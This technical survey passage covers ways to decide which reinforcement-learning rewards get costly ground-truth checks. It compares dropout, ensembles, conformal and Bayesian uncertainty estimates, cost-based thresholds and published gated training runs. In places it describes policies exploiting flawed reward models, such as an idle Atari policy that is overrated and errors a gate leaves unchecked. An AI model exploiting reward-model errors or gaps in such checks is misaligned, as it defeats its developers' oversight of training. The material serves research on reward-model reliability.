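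A reward model that gives every answer an 80% chance of being correct, when 80% of them are, has an ECE of zero, but a gate can't use those identical probabilities to choose which answers to check. Conversely, making all the dropout variances too large by the same factor worsens their calibration but doesn't change how they rank the answers.

In an early test on language models, Gleave and Irving (2022, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*) trained an ensemble of reward models, each with different random starting weights in its final layer and a different resample of the data. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was "only weakly correlated with model error". Using that uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random. They suspected that the members were too alike because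 all of them started from the same pretrained model, and they suggested pretraining several. If they are right, dropout has the same problem in a stronger form, since every mask selects part of a single trained network.

Calibration does matter for the reward itself. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to predict whether a coding agent's solution passes its tests. Two of their early models were almost equally good at picking the best of several solutions, with gains of 4.7% and 4.5%. When used as rewards for reinforcement learning, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The one that produced steady improvement had a calibration error about a third as large and an AUC 0.095 higher, where AUC measures how well the reward score separates passing from failing solutions. The experiment involved no uncertainty estimate, and with only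 two models we can't tell whether calibration or AUC was responsible. But the result is a good reason to test the reward scores themselves on the same labeled outputs, because a gate that checks one output in ten leaves the reward model's errors on the rest uncorrected.

### Outputs from later policies

Held-out examples from the reward model's original dataset are an easy test because they resemble its training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy toward outputs unlike that data. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* shows that reward models that perform similarly on familiar data can give very different rewards to a trained policy's outputs. A good result on the original dataset is therefore weak evidence that the gate will work during reinforcement learning.

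The choice of policy can change a result substantially. Shum and colleagues tested an older reward model, the SWE-Gym verifier, on solutions from three coding models. Its calibration error was 0.164 on OpenHands-LM-32B, 0.223 on Qwen3-Coder-Flash and 0.283 on Qwen3-Coder-Max. The calibration error of their own reward model instead fell from 0.080 on OpenHands-LM-32B to 0.047 on Qwen3-Coder-Max. Its training data included solutions from Qwen3-Coder models, which may explain the difference.

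Before the real run, a developer can approximate later outputs by training the policy briefly against the reward model with no gate and saving it at intervals. The errors that appear late in this run are the most important ones for a gate to catch. An alternative that takes less compute is to sample many outputs per prompt from the starting policy, for example 64, and keep the one with the highest score, which also selects for flaws in the reward model.

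The developer should compute the AUROC separately for each saved policy. Suppose the reward model misscores 5% of the early policy's outputs and 40% of the late policy's, and every late output has a higher variance than every early one. Even if the variance is unrelated to errors within each policy, pooling equal numbers of outputs from both gives an AUROC of 0.75. Such a variance would usefully raise the trigger rate as the policy drifts. But at any given step all the outputs come from one policy, so the gate would find errors no better than random selection would.

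### The rivals to dropout

The labels from this test can also be used to evaluate other uncertainty estimates. The main alternatives differ in how much compute they need and in what leads them to assign an output high uncertainty.

| Estimator | What it takes to train | Cost of scoring one output | Uncertainty is high when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout throughout the network | one network | $T$ full passes | the score changes when units are missing |
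| Dropout on the head | one network | one full pass, $T$ passes of the head | the same, for the last layer only |
| Separate ensemble | $M$ networks | $M$ full passes | independent training runs disagree |
| Ensemble of heads | one backbone, $K$ small heads | one full pass, $K$ small heads | the heads disagree |
| Ensemble of adapters | one backbone, $K$ adapters | $K$ full passes | the adapted networks disagree |
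| SNGP | one modified network | one full pass | the features are far from the training data |
| Bayesian last layer | one network and a matrix | one full pass | training data rarely varied in this direction |
| Conformal interval | one network and a calibration set | one full pass | the model predicts a wide range of rewards |

Separately trained ensembles take the most compute. The Alignment Forum post *neural uncertainty estimation for alignment* describes training about a dozen models and measuring uncertainty by the spread of their answers, and calls the twelvefold increase in compute "steep". The models can reach different solutions but still share errors that come from common data or pretraining.

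Small ensembles share most of the network. One version puts several heads on a fixed backbone. Another gives each member a *low-rank adapter*, a pair of small matrices whose product adjusts each large weight matrix, so the members' features can differ too. *RewardUQ* describes two penalties that help heads and adapters trained on comparisons. The first keeps each member near its own random starting weights, which stops the members from becoming identical. The second pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero. Without the second penalty, the members' scores can differ by arbitrary constants, making the members appear to disagree even when their preferences match.

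A spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP) is designed to make uncertainty depend on distance from the training data. Spectral normalization limits how much each layer can stretch its input. In networks whose layers add a correction to their input, as language models' layers do, this also helps keep different inputs from ending up with nearly the same features. A Gaussian process replaces the usual output layer, and its variance rises as an output's features move away from those seen in training. Researchers have used an SNGP to route uncertain comparisons to a stronger AI judge, but none of the work described here tests an SNGP against dropout.

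A Bayesian last layer keeps an ordinary linear head and computes how well the data determine its weights. In the version *RewardUQ* tested, $z$ is the vector of features for an output, and the uncertainty is

$$u(z)=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{comparisons}}(z^+-z^-)(z^+-z^-)^\top,$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ belong to the preferred and rejected responses and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior. Suppose there are two features, $\lambda=1$, and in 99 comparisons the responses differ by 1 in the first feature and never in the second. Then $H$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. An output with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1. As explained earlier, head-only dropout would give the second output almost no variance.

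Each new comparison adds a term to $H$, so the uncertainty shrinks with data, as epistemic uncertainty should. But this version omits a weighting that the full calculation includes, so the preference labels affect $u$ only if they changed the features. As a result, $u$ is low in regions with plentiful data, even where the linear head fits that data badly.

Conformal methods predict an interval for the true reward and use a labeled calibration set to adjust its width. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to predict a series of quantiles, which divide the range of possible rewards into slices of equal probability. For each calibration output, they take the narrowest single slice, then the narrowest block of two adjacent slices, and so on, and count the slices in the first block that contains the true reward. With 999 calibration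 outputs and a target of 90% coverage, they take the 900th smallest count. The interval for a new output is its narrowest block of that many adjacent slices, and a wide interval signals an unreliable score.

The 90% coverage holds on average if new outputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set, but reinforcement learning breaks that condition. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shift during training may make the intervals less reliable. The interval width also includes aleatoric uncertainty, so a gate based on it may trigger checks that do little to improve the reward model.

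### Comparisons on reward models

Four studies compare MC dropout with some of these alternatives. They suggest that dropout variance carries some information about errors, though often less than the alternatives do, and that the main advantage of MC dropout over a full ensemble is that it needs less compute. None of the four measures how well a reward model's dropout variance ranks the model's errors on the outputs of a policy in training, and a gate depends on that ranking.

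*RewardUQ* is the broadest study of language reward models. It compares four methods: 20 small heads on a fixed backbone, eight low-rank adapters, a Bayesian last layer, and MC dropout with 20 masks. The dropout version, described earlier, takes its reward from a language model's own response probabilities. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains that model on comparisons, and the implied reward is

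$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log Z(x).$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt and cancels when comparing two responses. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its words, so longer responses may get larger variances just because they are longer. The results may not carry over to dropout on an ordinary reward head.

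The researchers trained reward models on three sets of comparisons: UltraFeedback (about 62,000), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000). They started from either general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion, which were Qwen3 models further trained on about 26 million comparisons. Because of the computation required, they tested adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. They chose each method's settings on UltraFeedback, including a dropout rate of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, and then tested all the models on RewardBench.

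For each response they form an interval $r \pm \beta u$, where $u$ is the method's uncertainty and $\beta$ is 2 for dropout. A preference counts as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. For example, scores of 3 and 1 with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5 give intervals of 2.2 to 3.8 and 0 to 2, so the preference is confident. If the first standard deviation were 0.6, the intervals would overlap. Let $w$ be the share of pairs ranked correctly, and let $CT$ and $CF$ be the shares of all pairs that are confident and true or confident and false. The ranking score is

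$$RS_\alpha=\frac{CT}{w+\alpha(1-w)}-\frac{CF}{(1-w)+\alpha w},\qquad \alpha=0.2.$$

The Bayesian last layer had the highest score in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. Model size and initialization had the largest effects, though returns from size diminished, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in larger models. The two methods with a fixed backbone did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from general Qwen3 models, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change the features during training. Calibration differed little between methods, and the calibration error of the predictions typically stayed below 0.10 for all of them.

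The ranking score depends on the model's accuracy as well as on how well its uncertainty detects errors. Suppose 60% of a model's correct preferences and 30% of its wrong ones are confident. The score is 0.35 if the model ranks 70% of pairs correctly and 0.48 if it ranks 90% correctly, although its uncertainty separates right from wrong equally well in both cases. With $\alpha=0$, both scores would be 0.30. Some of the benefit of a better starting model may therefore come from better rewards rather than better uncertainty.

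The definition of confidence also uses the gap between the two scores. Even if every response had the same uncertainty, pairs with wide gaps would still count as confident and pairs with narrow gaps as unconfident, and the reward model ranks pairs with wide gaps correctly more often. *RewardUQ* doesn't include this constant-uncertainty baseline, so its results don't show how much the dropout variance adds to the scores alone. The advice to start from a model already trained on preferences is sound either way, because better scores leave fewer errors for the gate to find.

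Pan and colleagues come closer to testing a gate. They added a small head to a Llama 3 reward model and trained it to predict helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer, overall scores in UltraFeedback, and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. For each method, they then kept the half of the test outputs with the lowest estimated uncertainty. They report the squared error on that half, which is the risk at 50% coverage, and $R^2$, the share of the variation in true ratings that the predictions explain.

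| Method | HelpSteer error | $R^2$ | UltraFeedback error | $R^2$ | PKU-SafeRLHF error | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.611 | 0.357 | 1.481 | 0.563 | 0.173 | 0.850 |
| MC dropout | 0.437 | 0.369 | 0.949 | 0.607 | 0.073 | 0.863 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.433 | 0.395 | 0.473 | 0.632 | 0.110 | 0.881 |
| Split conformal | 0.544 | 0.378 | 1.345 | 0.609 | 0.159 | 0.866 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 0.432 | 0.409 | 0.406 | 0.623 | 0.147 | 0.881 |
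| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.387 | 0.543 | 0.383 | 0.794 | 0.013 | 0.985 |

Dropout ranked last of the 13 uncertainty methods by $R^2$ on every dataset. It did much better by squared error, which was 28%, 36% and 58% lower than that of a random half. It beat the deep ensemble on PKU-SafeRLHF, but its error on UltraFeedback was twice the ensemble's. Split conformal's weak results are unsurprising if Pan and colleagues used its simplest form, which gives every output an interval of the same width and so can't rank the outputs.

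The two measures disagree because $R^2$ also depends on how much the true ratings vary. Dividing the squared error by $1-R^2$ gives the variance of the true ratings in each half. On PKU-SafeRLHF, this variance was 0.53 in the half that dropout kept and 1.15 in a random half. On the other two datasets, it was about 30% lower in the kept half than in a random half. Dropout therefore tended to keep outputs with similar ratings. This would happen if dropout uncertainty were higher for extreme scores, as the formula for a linear head predicts. A gate based on that uncertainty would then send very good and very bad outputs for ground-truth checks whether or not their scores were wrong.

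The table has two further limits as evidence about gates. First, keeping half the outputs means sending the other half to the ground-truth check, and a 50% trigger rate is usually far too high when the check is expensive. Second, the methods make different predictions, so a low error may come from a more accurate reward model instead of a better ranking by uncertainty. Reporting each method's error on the full test set would have separated these two explanations.

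Pan and colleagues' method would shrink an output's advantage during reinforcement learning as its interval widens, without any ground-truth check. They mention less reward hacking in their abstract, but all the experiments they report are offline, and they leave broader tests during reinforcement learning to future work.

### Comparisons in robotics and games

In robotics, dropout ranked cases less well than an ensemble but was better calibrated. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained a robot arm to plug in a USB connector. A network called a *safety critic* predicted the risk that each proposed action would lead to a violation such as excessive force. If the predicted risk or its uncertainty was too high, a separate recovery policy took over. They compared ten-pass dropout, an ensemble of five critics, and an *evidential* critic, which estimates both risk and uncertainty in one pass.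 The shifted conditions added unfamiliar objects and changed the cable layout.

| | Dropout | Ensemble | Evidential critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, familiar conditions | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, shifted conditions | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| ECE, familiar conditions | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| ECE, shifted conditions | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Time per decision | 4.2 ms | 8.2 ms | 2.6 ms |

A developer who looked only at calibration would have chosen dropout over the ensemble and gotten the worse ranking. The AUROC figures call for some caution, though, because Shithil and Liu don't state clearly whether the uncertainty was scored on detecting wrong predictions, failures or unfamiliar scenes. A separate test measured how well each critic recognized unsafe attempts in the shifted conditions. Dropout's balanced accuracy was 0.58, the same as a single critic with no uncertainty estimate, compared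 with 0.64 for the ensemble and 0.74 for the evidential critic.

Adding evidential uncertainty to a gate that used only predicted risk raised the robot's success rate on the USB task by 17 percentage points and cut unsafe events by 53%. No robot experiment used a dropout gate.

One of their tests would be worth repeating on a reward model. They trained the evidential critic on 20, 100 and 200 failures from one spot where the robot tended to get stuck, then measured its uncertainty on 50 further failures there. The uncertainty fell as the training data grew. Critics of dropout doubt that its variance falls with more data, so a developer could train the reward model on 10%, 50% and all of its labels for one type of output and check whether it does.

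In an older study, *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) tested whether dropout could expose a policy that exploits a learned reward. They learned rewards for five Atari games, using 12 ranked demonstrations per game. Their own method, Bayesian REX, samples many linear heads from a posterior distribution. For comparison, they trained a reward model with a dropout rate of 0.5 on its last layer and scored each policy with 50 masks. One policy did nothing. In three of the games it could survive for a very long time without scoring, so a reward model that adds a little reward for every moment of play will overrate it. The researchers treated a low fifth percentile of predicted return as the sign of risk. The table compares the policy that did nothing with the most skilled of four policies trained on the real score.

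| Game | Doing nothing: predicted mean | Fifth percentile | Skilled play: predicted mean | Fifth percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 171 | −3,386 | 64 | 11 |
| Space Invaders | 8 | −9 | 29 | 16 |
| Breakout | 6,051 | 3,912 | 56 | 29 |
| Enduro | 1,084 | 850 | 663 | 422 |
| Seaquest | 16,211 | 10,479 | 280 | 214 |

Dropout revealed the reward model's error on the idle policy in Beam Rider and Space Invaders. In the other three games, even the pessimistic estimate rated the idle policy far above skilled play. An ensemble of five networks gave the idle policy the lowest average prediction in every game, but its predictions for the other policies made little sense in Breakout and Seaquest.

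A gate would have done better than these results suggest, because it responds to the spread of the scores rather than to a pessimistic estimate. In Breakout and Seaquest, the distance from the mean to the fifth percentile was about 80 to 90 times as large for the idle policy as for skilled play, so a variance threshold would probably have triggered a check. Much of that difference came from adding up rewards over the idle policy's far longer games. In Enduro, where idle and skilled games were of similar length, the two distances were nearly equal (234 and 241), so the spread would not have singled out the idle policy.

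The comparison was also somewhat unfair to dropout, because Bayesian REX learned its features with several training tasks that the dropout model lacked. Policies trained on the dropout model's reward scored 53 in Breakout, compared with about 390 for Bayesian REX, and zero in Seaquest, although they beat the other methods in Beam Rider. Some of the failures may therefore be due to a poor reward model more than a poor estimate of its uncertainty.

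Bayesian REX made the same mistake in Seaquest. Its fifth percentile was 843 for the idle policy and 25 for skilled play. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked demonstration of idle play and reran the inference, the idle policy's fifth percentile fell to −578, well below that of every other policy.

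## Choosing the threshold and the number of expensive checks

Even if dropout variance ranks errors well, the developer still has to decide how far down the ranking to check. Let $c$ be the cost of one ground-truth check, $L$ the harm that one wrong reward does to training, measured in the same units, and $p$ the probability that a score is wrong given its variance. Leaving the output unchecked costs $pL$ on average, so a check is worthwhile when

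$$pL > c, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

If a wrong reward does as much harm as five checks cost, the gate should check every output whose score has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the harm equals the cost of 20 checks, the cutoff falls to 5%. For ratings, the developer can replace the expected harm $pL$ with the expected squared error times the harm per unit of squared error.

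With correct/incorrect verdicts, the two possible mistakes may do different amounts of harm. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, analyze a cheap score $W$ between 0 and 1 alongside a reliable but costly verifier. They assume that $W$ is calibrated, so that 70% of the outputs with $W=0.7$ are correct. Let $h_+$ be the harm of rewarding an incorrect output and $h_-$ the harm of penalizing a correct one. Treating an output as correct then costs $(1-W)h_+$ on average, treating it as incorrect costs $Wh_-$, and checking it costs $c$. The best policy takes the cheapest of the three, so it checks when

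$$\frac{c}{h_-} < W < 1-\frac{c}{h_+}.$$

If $h_+$ equals ten checks and $h_-$ equals four, the gate should check outputs with $W$ between 0.25 and 0.90. If both harms are below two checks, no value of $W$ justifies a check. A calibrated score can still fail to separate one output from another, so Kiyani and colleagues also want a score that is often close to 0 or 1.

The harm $L$ is much harder to estimate than the resources a check uses. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that the post-training of language models is robust to erroneous rewards, which would make $L$ small and many checks unnecessary. The collapsed coding run that Shum and colleagues reported suggests that $L$ can be large. These results are compatible if the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. Random errors partly cancel over many updates, but the policy learns a trick that the reward model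 consistently overrates.

The harm from a wrong reward also depends on the other rewards in the group. Suppose a GRPO group has 16 outputs with rewards of +1 or −1, and the reward model wrongly gives a bad output +1. If the other 15 get −1, the bad output has an advantage of 3.9 and is the only one the update promotes. If eight good outputs also get +1, its advantage is 0.9.

A developer who can't put a number on $L$ can start from a budget and work out the value it implies. If the budget only covers checking outputs with at least a 10% chance of error, the developer is treating a wrong reward as ten times as bad as paying for a check, and can then consider whether that ratio seems reasonable.

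### From a variance to an error probability

The cost rule needs a probability, and a dropout variance of 0.6 isn't one. The labeled outputs from the earlier test supply the conversion. The simplest method is to sort them by variance, divide them into groups, and count the errors. Suppose 500 outputs give these results:

| Group of 100 outputs | Wrong scores |
|---|---|
| Lowest variance | 2 |
| Second | 5 |
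| Third | 9 |
| Fourth | 18 |
| Highest variance | 41 |

With $L=5c$, only the last group exceeds the 20% cutoff, so the gate checks a fifth of the outputs and catches 41 of the 75 errors. With $L=10c$, it checks the last two groups and catches 59 errors. The fourth group's error rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so we can't tell from these data whether its true rate is above or below the 20% cutoff.

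Logistic regression gives a smooth curve instead of steps. If the fitted probability of error is $\sigma(\beta_0+\beta_1\log s^2)$, where $s^2$ is the dropout variance and $\beta_1$ is positive, the cost rule turns into a variance threshold:

$$\tau=\exp\!\left(\frac{\log\frac{c}{L-c}-\beta_0}{\beta_1}\right).$$

With $\beta_0=-1$ and $\beta_1=0.8$, the threshold is 0.62 for $L=5c$ and 0.22 for $L=10c$.

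The regression can include other signals too. In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) combined a small language model's confidence in an answer with the share of other sampled answers that agreed with it. The confidence needed correcting because, on math problems, the small models gave even incorrect answers an average confidence of about 0.83. They refit the regression as new results came in from the expensive verifier. A dropout gate mostly sends high-variance outputs to the verifier, so the fit at low variance can be poor unless the developer also checks some outputs at random and weights each result by the inverse of its chance of being checked.

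### A fixed threshold or a fixed share

With a fixed threshold, the gate checks every output whose variance exceeds $\tau$. The number of checks varies from batch to batch, and the fraction of outputs checked shows how uncertain the reward model is about the current outputs. The gate can instead check a fixed share of each batch, such as the 10% of outputs with the highest variance. This keeps the number of checks constant, and the lowest variance among the checked outputs then reflects the model's uncertainty.

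If the gate checks a fixed share of outputs, the number of checks doesn't increase when the reward model gets worse. In a batch of 256 outputs, a 10% share is 26 checks. If 13 scores are wrong early in training, at least half of those checks go to correct scores. If 100 are wrong later, the gate still makes 26 checks and leaves at least 74 errors uncorrected.

A fixed threshold, by contrast, depends on the scale of the variances, which can change when the developer retrains the reward model or changes the dropout rate. The developer has to refit the threshold after each such change, while a fixed share needs no adjustment. A reasonable compromise is a threshold with a cap on checks per batch. If more outputs exceed the threshold than the cap allows, the gate checks those with the highest variance and records how many it skipped.

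Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Active Imitation Learning for Thermal- and Kernel-Aware LFM Inference*, used a fixed threshold on dropout variance, though not to check rewards. A small network decides when to move work between the cores of a simulated 64-core chip without overheating it. If the dropout variance of its prediction exceeds the threshold, a slower and more accurate model makes the decision. They chose the threshold on validation data and tested five values.

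| Threshold | Temperature violations | Runtime overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07% | 2.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.09% | 1.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.07% | 0.2% |
| 0.20 | 0.23% | 1.6% |
| 0.30 | 0.92% | 3.2% |

Lowering the threshold below 0.15 increased queries without reducing violations, and raising it to 0.30 multiplied violations by 13. At 0.15, the network needed only 0.12 queries per scheduling period. Removing the queries altogether lowered accuracy from 96.7% to 91.1%. A similar sweep on a reward model would take little extra work, since the developer can apply every threshold to the same set of labeled outputs.

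### A training run gated by repeated votes

The closest published example of a gated training run uses repeated votes instead of dropout. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to propose improvements to machine learning programs, such as a new activation function. The expensive ground-truth check was to implement the proposal, train the resulting system and measure whether it beat the original.

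Their reward model is a *critic*, a language model that reads descriptions of the original program and the proposal, compares them on a list of task-specific criteria, and predicts "improve", "tie" or "lose". They trained critics with 9 and 35 billion parameters on about 11,000 written critiques by Gemini 3.1 Pro, then used GRPO on about 15,700 proposals with known outcomes. The critics predicted the correct outcome 60.7% and 63.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for Gemini. When the smaller critic could reason freely instead of following the list of criteria, its accuracy fell from 54.6% to 40.3% during reinforcement learning.

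The critic writes 16 critiques of each proposal, and the uncertainty is the share that disagree with the most common verdict. If at most three disagree, that verdict sets the reward, which is +1 for "improve" and −1 for "tie" or "lose". If four or more disagree (an uncertainty of at least 0.25), the proposal goes to the ground-truth check. The critic's weights stay the same, so the critiques differ only because it samples different text each time. Dropout changes the network itself, so there's no reason to expect the two methods to catch the same errors at the same trigger rate.

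Bai and colleagues varied the threshold on held-out proposals and found that 0.25 sent about 30% of them to the check and caught about 70% of the critic's errors. The gate sent 36.3% of proposals during policy training, possibly because these came from the policy instead of Gemini, which had produced the held-out set. The share of errors caught during training is unknown because the critic's confident verdicts went unchecked.

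Each training method had a budget of 10,000 ground-truth checks. With 256 proposals per step, checking all of them used up the budget in about 40 steps, while the gated run lasted about 110. The table gives average scores across 11 areas of machine learning.

| Policy | Before training | Every proposal checked | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 18.75 | 19.57 | 25.21 |
| 35 billion parameters | 18.67 | 19.29 | 24.55 |

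The gated policies scored higher in seven of the 11 areas at both sizes. For the smaller gated policy, nearly a third of the average advantage came from time-series forecasting, where it scored 31.0 against 11.9. The saving also leaves out the critic, which wrote 4,096 critiques per step.

These results are good evidence that many imperfect rewards can be more useful than a few accurate ones. They are weaker evidence that the gate chooses well which proposals to check, because no run checked a random 36% of proposals for comparison. In a separate ablation, the larger policy learned from the critic's votes without any ground-truth checks. Its performance generally improved with more training, up to 160 steps, on the two reported tasks. The critic was therefore already a useful reward by itself, and the main comparison doesn't show how much the 10,000 checks added.

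### What these rates mean for a batch

Suppose the reward model misscores 200 of 1,000 outputs, and a gate performs as the critic's gate did on held-out proposals. It triggers 300 checks, which catch 140 errors. The other 60 errors remain among the 700 unchecked outputs, an error rate of 8.6%. Checking 300 outputs at random would catch about 60 errors and leave 20% of the unchecked scores wrong.

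The 20% error rate is an assumption. The critics' reported accuracy suggests a rate closer to 37%, but then 259 of the 300 checked verdicts would have to be wrong, whereas guessing at random among the three outcomes would get about 200 wrong. So the majority verdict of 16 votes was probably more accurate than the critics' reported accuracy suggests.

If each check takes 60 seconds and 64 can run at once, 300 checks take about 281 seconds and 1,000 take about 938, assuming the work divides evenly. When every check takes exactly a minute, 300 checks need five rounds, or 300 seconds, and 20 workers are idle in the last round. A developer who waits for the whole batch may as well run 320 checks, which take the same time.

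The gate in this example uses an average of 2.1 checks for each error it catches, compared with five for random selection. The threshold should depend on how many checks it takes to catch each additional error, not on that average. If the next 100 outputs in the ranking contain 15 errors, catching each of those takes about 6.7 checks, so extending the gate to them makes sense only if catching a wrong reward is worth more than 6.7 checks.

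### Thresholds with guarantees

Some methods set the threshold so that the gate misses no more than a chosen share of errors. A simple conformal version uses only the errors in the labeled set. With 99 errors and a target of missing at most 10%, the developer sorts the errors by variance and sets the threshold at the tenth smallest. A new error is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions among them, so its chance of falling below the threshold is 10%. However, the trigger rate is unpredictable. If the variance carries little information about errors, the gate has to check about 90% of outputs to meet the target.

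Like Pan and colleagues' conformal intervals, this threshold assumes that the distribution of errors stays the same, but every policy update changes it. The change is likely to be unfavorable because checks correct the high-variance errors, so the policy gains most from the errors that the gate misses. These can become more common while the threshold stays fixed. Retraining the reward model also breaks the assumption, because it changes the variances.

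Kiyani and colleagues avoid the assumption by adjusting the threshold continually. Their method accepts an output without a check if its score exceeds an upper threshold $\tau_A$. When a check reveals an incorrect output with score $w$, the threshold moves by

$$\eta\,\frac{\mathbf{1}\{w>\tau_A\}-\alpha}{q},$$

where $\alpha$ is the target share of incorrect outputs to accept, $\eta$ is a step size, and $q$ was the probability of checking that output. With $\alpha=0.15$ and $\eta=0.01$, an incorrect output from the accepted region, where the chance of a check was 10%, raises the threshold by 0.085. An incorrect output from the uncertain region, where every output gets a check, lowers it by 0.0015. The movements balance when 15% of incorrect outputs score above the threshold. A second threshold controls the rejection of correct outputs in the same way.

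The method works for any sequence of outputs, including those of a changing policy, but it has to check some confident outputs at random because it would otherwise never detect errors among them. The guarantee also adds an allowance to the target, which shrinks slowly. With $\eta=0.05$, a 10% chance of checking each confident output and 95% confidence, the allowance is 35 percentage points after 1,000 incorrect outputs, 10 points after 10,000 and 3 points after 100,000. The guarantee may therefore be too loose to be useful in a short training run.

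In a test on small Sudoku puzzles, a language model proposed one digit at a time. Checking every digit solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.32 checks per puzzle, the adaptive thresholds solved 43.1% with 2.87, and using the low-compute score alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest math problems, the low-compute score was less decisive and the savings were smaller. The adaptive thresholds reached 60% accuracy with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 when everything was checked.

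Hajihashemi and Shen tested the same method on a stream that alternated between blocks of easy and hard problems. The target was to accept at most 20% of incorrect answers. On math problems, the method accepted 77% of them with one small model as the cheap verifier and 58% with another. It also missed the target on the other three datasets. The math stream had only 400 problems with five answers each, so the allowance may have been large enough to permit those rates. Their own method, which chooses between the two small models and uses the regression described above, accepted 16% of incorrect answers and sent 20% of answers to the expensive verifier. They didn't test the regression without the choice of models, so either part could account for the improvement.

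*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) offers a guarantee that holds at every moment of a run, for language models trained with verifiable rewards. Its standard version runs the verifier on every output, so it would save no checks. Another variant verifies a random share $\pi$ of outputs and keeps the guarantee, but the bound on the expected time to approve a new threshold grows by a factor of up to $1/\pi$. If 10% of outputs are verified, the bound can be up to ten times as long, and the policy keeps changing while the new threshold awaits approval.

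### Ranking by predicted reward and diversity as well

When the number of checks is fixed, uncertainty doesn't have to be the only basis for the ranking. Abdollahi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, used a broader rule to improve chip designs. A language model rewrites the code that describes a circuit, and quick simulations discard rewrites that change what the circuit does. Commercial synthesis software then measures the area, power and delay of ten of the remaining designs per round. Five reward models score each design $D$, and the rule picks the set $E$ of ten designs that maximizes

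$$\sum_{D\in E}\big(\mu(D)+0.5\,\sigma(D)\big)-0.2\sum_{D_i\neq D_j\in E}\mathrm{sim}(D_i,D_j),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean score, $\sigma$ measures the disagreement among the five models, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures the similarity of two designs. Suppose one design has a mean of 0.9 and a disagreement of 0.1, and another has 0.2 and 0.8. Ranking by uncertainty alone puts the second design first. Before the similarity penalty, this rule gives the first design 0.95 and the second 0.6.

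The rule suits a search for the best design, where an error about a mediocre candidate hardly matters. Reinforcement learning also uses the scores of mediocre outputs, so the case for including predicted reward in the rule is less clear. An overrated output is dangerous because the update makes it more likely, which is a reason to check high scores first. But a gate that checks only high scores would leave underrated outputs uncorrected.

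Checking a diverse set of outputs helps with retraining the reward model, but not with correcting rewards in the current update. If ten nearly identical outputs have wrong scores, the developer has to check all ten to correct their rewards. For retraining, one or two of those results may be enough, and the other checks would be more useful on different outputs.

Abdollahi and colleagues removed parts of their method while keeping the synthesis budget fixed. The best design's normalized score fell from 0.98 to 0.92 without the diversity penalty and to 0.72 when they picked designs at random after the simulations. They never removed the uncertainty term alone, so the experiment supports ranking by predicted reward and diversity but doesn't show whether the uncertainty term helped.

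### Gating the whole reward model

Every rule so far assumes that the reward model is good enough to score most outputs. DyNA-PPO, a method for designing DNA and protein sequences, tests that assumption first. Dohan, Colwell and colleagues developed it in *Model-based reinforcement learning for biological sequence design* for laboratory experiments that measure large batches of sequences in a few rounds. Between rounds, the policy can train on scores simulated by models fitted to the measurements so far. If none of these models predicts held-out measurements well enough, the method skips the simulated training and updates the policy only on laboratory results.

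*AdaLead* (2020), which compares search methods for sequence design, specifies both gates used in a reimplementation. A model must reach a cross-validation score of 0.5 to join the ensemble used in place of laboratory measurements. The policy then trains on the ensemble for up to 20 simulated rounds, but training stops early if the ensemble's standard deviation exceeds twice its value in the first simulated round.

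A variance threshold for individual outputs can't replace the first test. If the reward model is wrong about 45% of outputs and the budget allows checks on 10%, at least 35% of all rewards will be wrong even if the variance ranks the outputs perfectly. The stopping rule could work with dropout directly, because it compares uncertainty with its starting value. A developer could pause training when the batch's average dropout standard deviation doubles, without knowing what any particular value means. This rule would miss a decline in accuracy that leaves the variance unchanged, so the developer would still need to measure the reward model's accuracy on recent outputs. DyNA-PPO's cross-validation has a similar gap, because it tests each model on sequences the laboratory has already measured rather than those the policy will propose next.

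## Combining checked and unchecked rewards in a policy update

After the gate chooses which outputs to check, many groups contain two kinds of reward. With a 10% trigger rate, a group of 16 outputs typically has one or two rewards from the ground-truth check and the rest from the reward model. The simplest approach is to pool the rewards and compute advantages as usual, but this can make the advantages badly wrong because each one depends on every reward in the group.

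The most basic problem is that checked and unchecked rewards can be on different scales. Suppose a reward model trained on comparisons gives three proofs scores of 6.2, 5.8 and 5.1, and the gate sends a fourth to a proof checker, which accepts it and returns 1. The fourth proof's GRPO advantage is −1.70, so the update lowers the probability of the only proof known to be correct.

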